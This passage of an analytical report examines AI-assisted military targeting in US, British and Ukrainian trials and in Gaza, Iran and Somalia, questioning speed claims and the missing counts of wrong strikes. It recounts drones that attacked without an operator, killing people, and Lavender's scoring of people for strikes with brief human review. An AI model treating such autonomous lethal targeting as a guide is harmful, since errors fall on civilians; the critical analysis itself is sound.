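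In DASH-3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on harder problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the plans from the best of several tools were "viable and tactically valid", against 48% of the plans people wrote. The second figure appears to cover the human crews in general, so it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew.

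Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems involved ships, satellites and cyber operations, but most participants had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could process them.

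The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at using many new documents, as war can require, but weaker evidence about experienced staff doing familiar work. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out. The organisers added the effects of weather by hand, so DASH-3 does not show whether the software would still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

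A tactically valid plan can still be aimed at the wrong building. Neither the DASH-2 result nor the published DASH-3 scores measure target vetting, because DASH-2 began with an already identified target and the DASH-3 scores measure the quality of the plan.

MASH came closer. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said its tools helped to "identify and categorize potential entities" before proposing what to do about them. The published gain in speed is one captain's estimate. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying the team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the team had also had a week to get used to the work, while developers sat behind them and fixed what they disliked. A comparison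 with a second team that spent the same week without the tool would have shown how much. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers of a later sprint changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. This could be a very good test of oversight, since a plan that was permissible when the software wrote it may be forbidden ten minutes later. Henley reports that software recorded how the crews performed in each run, but gives no times or error rates.

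### Putting the software in soldiers' hands

DASH took place in a laboratory, but the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant for use in the field, and the Army has expanded its trials quickly. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division first used NGC2 to fire a howitzer on 15 September 2025, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported from Colorado. By February 2026 they had gone from one networked artillery system to six, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). In May they used NGC2 across two brigades. In July a ten-day test in the Californian desert involved about 10,000 people and 90 technologies, according to Military Times (2026).

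Speed was the main selling point. Colonel Charles Brown, the division's artillery commander, says in the U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’* that every second cut from the kill chain reduces the risk to a formation. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* describes the first shots as faster and more reliable than with older systems. These claims are plausible, but to judge what was given up for speed, one would need the old time, the new time and a list of what people did during each.

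Messages can travel faster without anyone delegating authority. The U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* describes a trial in Hawaii in which a forward observer started a fire mission, the request travelled through the digital network and a gun crew fired. Forward observers called for artillery fire long before such networks existed. In the first Colorado exercise, the targeting process ran from division headquarters down to the guns, so headquarters was still part of it. These accounts show information moving down to small units, but not a lieutenant approving strikes that previously needed a colonel. The Pentagon does want authority to move as well. GAO's list of functions expected from the Pentagon's future command systems includes managing authorities, such as the rules of engagement, and letting subordinate commanders carry out broad orders in a decentralised way.

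The February exercise included jammers. Units can overcome jamming by finding another way to send their messages, which is valuable and keeps headquarters involved in the decision. A tougher trial would leave a company with no link for six hours. The organisers could then see what it fired at, how out of date its no-strike list became, and whether it held back from striking buildings that nobody was shooting from.

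After the July test, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told the U.S. Army that the system was "functional but not optimized" and that the division would spend a year refining how to fight with it. In August, the GAO reported that the Army had no full cost estimate and no detailed schedule for equipping 11 divisions and four corps by 2032, according to MeriTalk. The auditors warned that soldiers might lack reliable access to communication tools, DefenseScoop reported. Units may then have to decide alone because their equipment is late, regardless of the doctrine on delegation.

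Britain's equivalent is Asgard, a British Army network that links sensors, software and weapons. The Army tried it on a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, and officials said that it cut decision times from hours to minutes. That could mean a twelvefold cut, from two hours to ten minutes, or a hundredfold cut, from ten hours to six minutes. The claim also doesn't specify who used to spend those hours or on what. If a company's request once waited in a queue at brigade headquarters, the new system may have saved time by removing the queue or by removing the headquarters from the decision.

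The clearest example of approval in the field comes from Rozouvan's conversations with Palantir in May 2026. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targets and pass them on. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, said a person remains in the loop, but the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting within the law. Palantir's representatives indicated that some European forces are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

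A soldier who can see the target through binoculars may be the best person to approve it. If the soldier sees only a box on a small map, an officer at a desk with several screens would probably do better. Palantir's description fits either situation. It also doesn't establish whether the soldier was confirming targets a commander had already validated or making the decision by tapping the screen. A phone also needs a link, and if the link fails, an approval can be delayed or become impossible to withdraw.

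### A hundred times what?

Several of these results could be reported as a hundredfold improvement, but they describe different things. In Scarlet Dragon, 20 people did the work of 2,000 at about the same level of performance. DASH-2's software wrote its plans in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, which is 120 times faster. Officials forecast an increase from 55 targets a day to 5,000, which would be 91-fold.

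The 120-fold gain also applies to only one step. If choosing a weapon takes 16 minutes of a 60-minute decision cycle, the software shortens the whole cycle to about 44 minutes, making it about 1.4 times as fast. To make the whole cycle a hundred times faster, an army would have to finish it in 36 seconds, including the judgement that took ten minutes in the earlier example.

The measured time savings depend on what the software is compared with. The DASH-3 crews were working outside their speciality, which made the software look better. Before Maven, analysts worked across several unconnected systems, so almost any shared system would have saved them time, even without AI. To isolate the effect of the AI, the same crews would need to work through similar targets on the same shared map, once with the AI's recommendations and once without, and the timing would need to include the human check.

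### What the auditors found

The GAO looked at the whole programme behind these trials, which the Pentagon calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025. The programme began in 2019 with the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

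By April 2025 the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its spending or track its progress. Several regional and specialist commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to the goal. People who ran successful experiments had not shared the lessons widely, and officials of the 18th Airborne Corps said that without written guidelines other units would struggle to repeat what was done in Scarlet Dragon. The auditors also found that secrecy rules were too restrictive, and nobody they spoke to knew of anyone working on the problem. A reviewer may therefore be barred from the network that holds a second source.

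The GAO credited the experiments with progress. US Central Command told the GAO that the number of targets the command could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold after it adopted tools from another series of trials, the Global Information Dominance Experiments. This is the command's own figure, and it does not measure whether the targets were the right ones.

The audit covered money and coordination, so it is not evidence that reviewers were missing errors. But an organisation that can't measure its progress in connecting its computers probably doesn't have good figures on how often its staff approve a wrong target. The Pentagon agreed with two of the three recommendations and partly agreed with the third, which called for a framework, saying that a management process already being set up would serve that purpose. In early 2026 the GAO still listed all three as open.

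Independent testers could supply the missing figures. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the mission of the Pentagon's operational test office as "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". In a separate report, the GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers when it plans a purchase and to keep seeking users' views. To assess oversight, the testers would mainly need to count how many wrong targets people approved, a number that none of the results above includes.

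### What is missing from a training range

On a range, nearly everything that looks like a target is one, because the organisers put it there. This makes the software look more accurate than it would be where targets are rarer. If half the vehicles on the range are launchers, 80% of the "launcher" labels from the detector in the earlier example will be right, compared with 31% on a road where one vehicle in ten is a launcher. Staff who learned on the range to trust the labels would keep trusting them on that road, where most "launcher" labels are wrong.

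Nobody lives in the target buildings used in an exercise, and none of them has changed from a barracks to a clinic since an analyst last updated the file. Outdated records therefore rarely come up unless someone plants them. Approving the wrong dummy target kills nobody, while hesitating worsens the time that the organisers are recording. This could make participants less careful than usual, but they might also be more careful because generals and journalists are watching.

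Most of the published numbers come from people with something to gain, such as the companies that sell the software or the commands that asked for it. That is a reason to discount vague praise more than specific admissions. Claude and Ohlund both volunteered unflattering details about their own experiments, which makes their figures more believable.

Exercises should give better evidence than war in one respect, because the organisers can check whether targets were identified correctly. After the July test, the Army could have compared every target the division approved with the actual positions of the opposing force's vehicles, and perhaps it did. After a real strike on a building, it can take months to find out who was inside.

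## Ukraine: small units and a shared digital map

Ukraine is the longest wartime test of letting people near the sensor decide what to strike. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, drone crews, gun batteries and local commanders have used shared digital maps to find and strike targets, often without asking a distant headquarters. The evidence is harder to assess than evidence from an exercise because crews aren't told afterwards which decisions were right, and most of the figures come from a government at war or from admirers of its software.

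### Three programs

The shared map, Delta, combines drone video, satellite pictures, radio intercepts and soldiers' reports. Users open it on a phone, tablet or laptop, and their level of command determines what they can see. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started building it in 2016, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023.

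Kropyva is popular with the artillery. Cooper explains in *….and now something entirely different…* that when a soldier marks an enemy position, the program sends it to nearby guns and coordinates their fire. Kropyva and Delta share data but are not fully integrated.

*GIS Arta* takes target positions from drones, rangefinders and phones and passes each request for fire to the nearest available gun, which earned it the nickname "Uber for artillery". The guns can therefore be far apart. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* reports that they can fire and move on within minutes, before the Russians shoot back. On some parts of the front, Russian guns outnumbered Ukrainian ones 20 to one.

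### From a sighting to a strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, follows one sighting through the system in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A reconnaissance drone's video enters Vezha, Delta's video module, where an AI platform called Avengers flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the video and labels the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, for example as a "howitzer", a "car" or "unknown". They then publish it on the map with the coordinates, time, image and their username. A strike crew can message them to ask whether the vehicle is still moving.

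In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) describe a faster case that they watched. A red frame appeared on a video screen around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, and the officer then shared the coordinates and footage of the miss with two more units, whose drone crews could try again.

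In both accounts, confirming a target mostly means one person looking at a video. Intelligence analysts may correct the entry later, but the strike doesn't have to wait for them. There is often a second look, because the pilot of an attack drone sees the target through its camera on the way in. This provides new evidence in the last seconds before impact, but the pilot expects to see what is marked on the map.

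Delta also helps prevent double counting. Crews can attach later observations and their sources to the same object, so a user can see that three reports came from one drone. This works only if crews add to existing entries instead of creating new ones. Andreasen wants American units to practise with duplicate reports and out-of-date tracks, so he evidently doesn't think software has eliminated either problem.

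No central staff could check everything on the map. In late 2024 soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. By June 2026 they were adding more than 8 million objects a month, or about three every second, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. (The two counts may not cover the same kinds of object.)

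### How much faster

Deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko told Business Insider that before Delta, passing on a detected target for a strike could take up to 72 hours (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2025). In Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, the army's 8th Corps gives a similar figure for written target reports, which its new Target Hub module in Delta has made unnecessary. *Ukraine Conflict* reports that some requests for fire through GIS Arta now take under a minute, while The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* gives one to two minutes.

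| What people timed | Before | After | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a detected target | Up to 72 hours | Minutes | Deputy defence minister |
| Target report and decision, 8th Corps | Up to 3 days | Minutes | The corps itself |
| Reported position to first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes | A battalion's chief of staff, to the New York Times |
| Response to a fire request, GIS Arta | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute to 2 minutes | Press reports |
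| Engaging an unplanned target, Kropyva | 3 minutes | 1 minute | Cooper |

The shortest times can't include the shell's flight over long distances. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute, calculates that a shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres. It puts the fastest Russian targeting cycles at three minutes and calls that close to the physical limit. The battalion officer's figure, which amounts to a four- to sevenfold gain, is probably the most useful in the table because it has a clear start and finish and comes from somebody who does the work.

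The two figures of about three days come from different periods, so one does not confirm the other. Myronenko was talking about the time before Delta. The 8th Corps had Delta and still sometimes waited three days, because somebody had to write a report, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision. The shared map did not remove that delay, so the corps had to change its procedure.

Some of those three days may have been spent checking targets. If so, it was a poor check for anything that could move, because by the time the approval arrived, the howitzer might be gone and something else might be parked under the same trees.

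### What a crew may strike alone

Higher commanders still set priorities, unit boundaries and restrictions, and decide who has authority to attack. Within those limits, the commander responsible for an area can strike a valid target there with any available weapon, and can delegate that authority in advance. In Andreasen's example, the vehicle is inside the unit's area and the local commander has already delegated the decision, so the unit can attack at once.

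Andreasen doesn't list the targets that always need approval from above, such as an occupied house, and practice probably differs between units. In the 8th Corps, Target Hub shows which units could hit a target, and somebody then orders one of them to do it. An officer of the First Corps Azov described another arrangement in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. For attacks on Russian supply routes, each unit gets its own section of road and hunts there for the vehicles and cargoes that intelligence staff say matter most.

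Several tools help Ukrainian forces avoid attacking or jamming one another. Delta shows friendly positions. Drone crews enter the time, place and purpose of their flights in a shared schedule so that they don't jam one another, and an application called UA DroneID distinguishes Ukrainian drones from Russian ones. At the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the video software put blue frames around Ukrainian forces and orange ones where it was hard to tell friend from foe. The orange frames are useful because they show officers what to check again.

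However, the map shows only what people report. The Kyiv Independent describes a National Guard commander who concealed a battlefield problem, which led to the deaths of soldiers in another unit. It blames a Soviet-style culture in which officers avoid responsibility. If a commander hid the loss of a trench in the same way, the map could show Russian troops as friendly or omit Ukrainian troops who had retreated to a new position.

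### Where the delegation came from

Ukraine had the Delta software for years before most of its army would use it. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told Méheut and Konovalova that the army largely stuck to paper maps and radios until Russian columns were heading for Kyiv in 2022. Honchar then used Delta to combine intelligence, including tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. Within days, Ukrainian troops were attacking Russian weak points. Janes reports that the defence minister ordered the use of Delta at every level of the armed forces only in August 2025.

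Some of the delegation was deliberate policy. Zagorodnyuk, defence minister from 2019 to 2020, told Fortune (2022) that the core of the pre-war reforms was to hand decisions to the lowest possible level. As a former minister, he has reason to credit the reforms. In NV's *Inside the War*, however, Azov's commander, Prokopenko, associates delegated authority especially with units that grew out of the volunteer movement, as Azov did.

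Cheap drones may have changed more than either small units or the shared digital map. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million small attack drones a year. A platoon that once had to ask for artillery can now have its own camera and its own bomb, and it needs no software to make the decision itself. Shortages of artillery ammunition also pushed units towards drones.

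The number of strikes alone would not have forced the army to delegate. In June 2026 troops logged an average of over 6,600 drone strikes a day. If a central staff spent 14.4 minutes on each, as in the earlier example, it would need about 130 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, which a large army could find. But that review would be too slow for a moving target, such as a soldier running along a tree line.

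Even with the software, some commanders remain unwilling to delegate decisions. Insiders told Euromaidan Press that the army can still be top-heavy and that junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* warns that live drone video also tempts brigade commanders to micromanage, much as it tempted the American generals Singer described.

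So the software seems to have made delegation faster where war, policy or habit had already produced it. A recent exercise in Germany fits this reading. According to Andreasen, a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped an American armoured brigade that had far more firepower and plenty of computers of its own. He calls the lesson organisational. But the Ukrainians brought Delta as well as their habits, so the exercise can't separate the effects of the two. Andreasen is also urging the US Army to buy Delta.

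### AI in the video and in the last seconds

Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, far more than people could watch closely. According to the defence ministry, Avengers finds 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes and takes about 2.2 seconds for each. The ministry's figures don't include a false-alarm rate.

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says in Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. His estimate and the ministry's can both be right. For example, if 60% of vehicles are visible and the software finds 70% of those, it finds 42% of the total. The War Zone shows Russian trucks painted with white stripes and swirls, apparently to confuse the software.

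Matviyuk wants drone operation to rely less and less on people, but his company leaves the strike to a human operator, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it did the same.

AI can also steer a drone in the last seconds of an attack, when jamming often cuts the radio link. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the link fails. A person has decided to attack but may no longer be able to call it off. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes another 18 seconds to arrive, which is enough time for somebody to walk out of a house.

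The guidance can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Andreasen reports that in 2026 experienced Ukrainian pilots still often preferred to fly the final approach by hand. They destroyed more targets that way, and they could tell when the software had locked on to the wrong object.

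Another way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a hair-thin optical fibre that unspools behind it. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot can see the drone's video and steer it until impact. Both armies turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 after trouble with AI guidance. As long as the cable doesn't break, it is clearly better for human oversight than AI guidance.

The Azov officer told The War Zone that the corps's drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. Corps policy leaves the decision to the operator because the corps does not want to rely too much on AI, but the officer said the whole process could run without people "if necessary". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes such a policy harder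 to enforce.

At least one Ukrainian developer says this has already happened. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts the claim that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers, in a single test about two years earlier. Ukrainian rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. According to the article, Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't.

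### Front lines and cities

Few civilians remain along much of the front, and crews usually watch the target live. Under those conditions, Ukraine's experience strongly supports local decisions about moving military targets, since a distant approver would add delay and probably little knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about strikes on city buildings chosen from a database, because an old target file would not show the children that a crew may see in a school yard if it watches for ten minutes.

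The conditions already change within Ukraine as drones fly farther. Azov's modified drones reach up to 250 kilometres behind the front and fly over roads such as the one from Rostov through Mariupol to Donetsk. Civilians live along these roads and presumably drive on them. A camera can show that a vehicle is a fuel tanker but not whether the fuel is for a tank regiment or a hospital generator.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider, its software had learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. A pilot might have steered better or called off the attack. But people chose to send a drone after propane tanks in a city, so the software alone isn't to blame for the deaths.

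Ukraine also does not show what units do when they lose the network. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, and the satellite internet service Starlink has given the front reliable access to them. Jamming has mainly been aimed at the links to individual drones. Ukrainian crews have therefore been able to make their own decisions using shared information, which an army cut off from its satellites could not do.

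The largest gap is in the record of mistakes. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, Delta has collected 820,000 reports on the results of attacks over the past year, and confirmed drone strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. These totals count hits but don't show how many of the people hit were civilians, Ukrainian soldiers or Russians trying to surrender. If one strike in a thousand was wrong, there were about 200 wrong strikes in June alone. CEPA's *The Heart of War* quotes a claim that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire", but judging that claim would require friendly fire rates from before and after the tools were introduced.

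The ministry also rewards units for confirmed hits. This gives crews a reason to film and report their strikes, but perhaps also to fire when they are unsure. Since Delta never deletes data, the ministry could have people outside the units review a random sample of strikes and compare errors on targets that Avengers flagged with errors on targets that people found. The sample would miss an important group of strikes, those in which the drone lost its link before impact and so sent back no picture of what it hit.

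## Machine-made target lists in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

In Gaza and Iran, much of the targeting started from a list, and the person approving a strike might see only a name or a set of coordinates, whereas Ukrainian drone crews usually see the vehicle or soldier they are about to strike. Outsiders know about the Gaza and Iran campaigns mainly from anonymous officers and official totals. For the American campaign in Somalia, researchers have also compared civilian deaths before and after the military began using the software.

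### Scoring people in Gaza

Israel's military used several programs to choose targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marked buildings, and Lavender marked people. According to The Conversation, a third program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when somebody Lavender had marked came home, often to their family.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one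 point. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat rescue workers' habits as suspicious.

According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen somebody or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that the software was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

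The 10% figure probably means that one in ten people on Lavender's list did not belong there, which would be 3,700 out of 37,000. If Lavender had instead wrongly marked 10% of everyone it scored, the list would have contained some 200,000 people, because about two million people live in Gaza.

Confirming that the target was a man would catch few of these errors. It might reveal that a militant's phone now belonged to his sister, but not that a male target was a civil defence worker or had only a loose connection to an armed group. An officer who spent an hour on this check would have caught no more errors. To find the others, the officer would have had to read the intelligence behind the score.

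The list of 37,000 names was short enough to review more slowly. Twenty reviewers, each spending 14.4 minutes per name as in the earlier illustration, would have finished it in 37 days. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review them all in about 17 twelve-hour shifts.

By their own account, the officers knew the error rate, and the army had decided to accept it. Automation bias therefore doesn't fully explain what they described, and training on the machine's limits would have told them little. The experiment with Israeli military personnel described earlier may have found reluctance to trust software because it asked people for their own judgement, whereas in Gaza a general policy had already approved the lists.

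### What Israel says, and how far to trust the officers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Israel's military says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. According to Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*, the military did not deny that Lavender existed. In 2026, after the release of the film *NAZA*, the military repeated that highly trained people make its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

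These statements are compatible with much of the testimony, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. The disagreement is about what the officer did before approving it. The military could probably settle this by releasing its computer logs.

The six officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. Many outlets repeated the story without adding witnesses, so the wide coverage doesn't strengthen the evidence. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for the early stages of the war. Another passage, quoted by Common Dreams, has an officer identified as B. telling +972 that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". B. also recalled doing more checks at first. The account of very brief review seems credible for those weeks, partly because the officers were describing their own work in an unflattering way, but it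 can't show how common such review was across the army or later in the war.

### How many bystanders a strike could kill

The officers also said that, under a rule unrelated to Lavender's accuracy, the army accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

Suppose the army strikes 100 men whom Lavender has marked, each at home with 15 civilians, and everybody dies. If ten of the men are not operatives, 1,510 civilians die, almost nine-tenths of them in strikes on correctly identified men. Perfect software would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 160 civilians. If the army instead kept the flawed software but waited until no more than three civilians were near each man, the strikes would kill at most 310. Real strikes often kill fewer people than the limit allows, so these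 totals are much too high as estimates, but the comparison holds.

Where's Daddy? made the problem worse, because a person struck at home is likely to be with family. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, had led to the deaths of entire families.

Later reporting puts more weight on such policies. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. A report on that article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), recounts a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the attacks. Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, said that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked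 why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that these were the approved ones. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told Halevi to flatten buildings. According to the report, the AI systems came into use after that. By day 35 the military had announced 15,000 targets, about twice as many as in the whole 51-day campaign of 2014.

If those numbers are right, the pace was about 750 targets a day in the first two days and about 410 a day over the next 33. So the software does not seem to have increased the daily rate of strikes. It may have mattered more for supplying new targets once the approved list ran short, which would have let the bombing continue at a rate human analysts could not have supported. Ben Daniel's point about appearances also fits, since a long enough list can satisfy both a leader who wants buildings destroyed and a lawyer who wants a reason for each one.

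The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reaches a similar conclusion, that AI amplified existing failures and made them lead to deaths faster, but did not cause the death toll. This seems a better explanation than blaming the software or the policy alone, because a rule that accepts 15 deaths per target does far more harm with 37,000 potential targets than with a few hundred.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

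The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute. Hudson (2026) writes in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes.

US commands build target folders in peacetime, and many of the folders used on the first day must have been years old. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, but that figure doesn't measure how long staff spent preparing each target. A staff that had prepared 1,000 folders over five years would have had to finish fewer than four a week. The Arms Control Association reports that the White House's tally included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Factories do not move, and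 many headquarters and radar sites rarely do, so analysts could have studied them long before the war.

Preparing targets early has the opposite danger, because a building may have changed since its target folder was compiled. The school at Minab, discussed below, was on the first day's list. The United States chose the date of the attack, so there should have been time to look again. At an hour per target, 20 people could have checked the first 1,000 targets against recent images in just over four 12-hour shifts. Perhaps staff did check them and missed some errors. The military has not published how long people spent on each decision or how many sources they used to corroborate it. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that nobody could judge whether the military had vetted targets adequately without that information.

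After the first day, the average fell to about 325 targets a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Admiral Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets was "mostly exhausted". Once a staff has used up its prepared target folders, it has to find new targets during the war, and the number of strikes per day becomes a better guide to how rushed the reviewers are.

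### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Manson reports a fivefold gain from language models. An anonymous NGA official in her book, cited by CSIS, said this came on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would increase the number of targets fiftyfold, from about 100 a day to 5,000.

The figure of 5,000 predates the war. The GAO's April 2025 report gave it as a forecast for one corps's targeting team, and a year later it appeared as something Maven had achieved. The two claims may concern different headquarters, but the round number looks more like an estimate of capacity than a count of completed work.

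The Iran campaign did not need that capacity. Maven could supposedly have handled the first day's 1,000 targets without language models, and the average over the 38 days was about 340 a day, or 7% of 5,000. Something else must have limited the pace, such as the number of aircraft and bombs, the supply of worthwhile targets or the time people took to approve them. Manson herself told Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

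If approval did not limit the pace of strikes, reviewers could have spent longer on it with little delay. Suppose the software really could process 5,000 targets a day and the aircraft could strike only 340. The same 20 reviewers could then have spent 42 minutes on each of the 340 instead of 2.9 minutes on each of the 5,000. They would not have had this extra time if they had first reviewed all 5,000 to decide which to strike.

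CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because its interface lets people validate the labels that AI produces. The army targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was using the same interface. It makes checking possible, but whether judgement suffers depends on how people use it.

### What the speed achieved

Some of the claimed benefits are easy to believe, such as the faster threat warnings to aircrews described earlier. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in three seconds, but about 170 to 250 kilometres in the 20 to 30 minutes that a warning used to take, and could have passed the missile battery before the warning arrived.

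American officials also say that fast, continuous strikes kept Iran from rebuilding its forces, the Arms Control Association reports. According to The Washington Institute, Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

Others doubt that the strikes achieved much beyond destruction. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, places the war in a long series of strategic air power failures. O'Connor reported that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official,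 told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Cooper and the critics are partly talking about different things, since bombing can reduce the number of missiles a country has without making its government give in. The outcome also isn't a fair test of the software, because a better target list can't fix a war plan that depends on the wrong targets. The United States didn't win in Vietnam or Afghanistan either, despite having overwhelming firepower.

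The doubts still matter for oversight, because the usual reason for accepting quicker checks is that speed wins wars. If commanders strike the most valuable targets first, each additional thousand targets brings a smaller military gain, but the chance that any given building holds civilians does not fall. The case for slower checks is therefore weakest for a target such as a mobile launcher on the first morning, and it gets stronger as the campaign goes on.

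### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. According to Manson, the project chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis with Airwars, which supplied the records of alleged American strikes and the civilians reported killed in them. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts shown in the first, second and last rows below.

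| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

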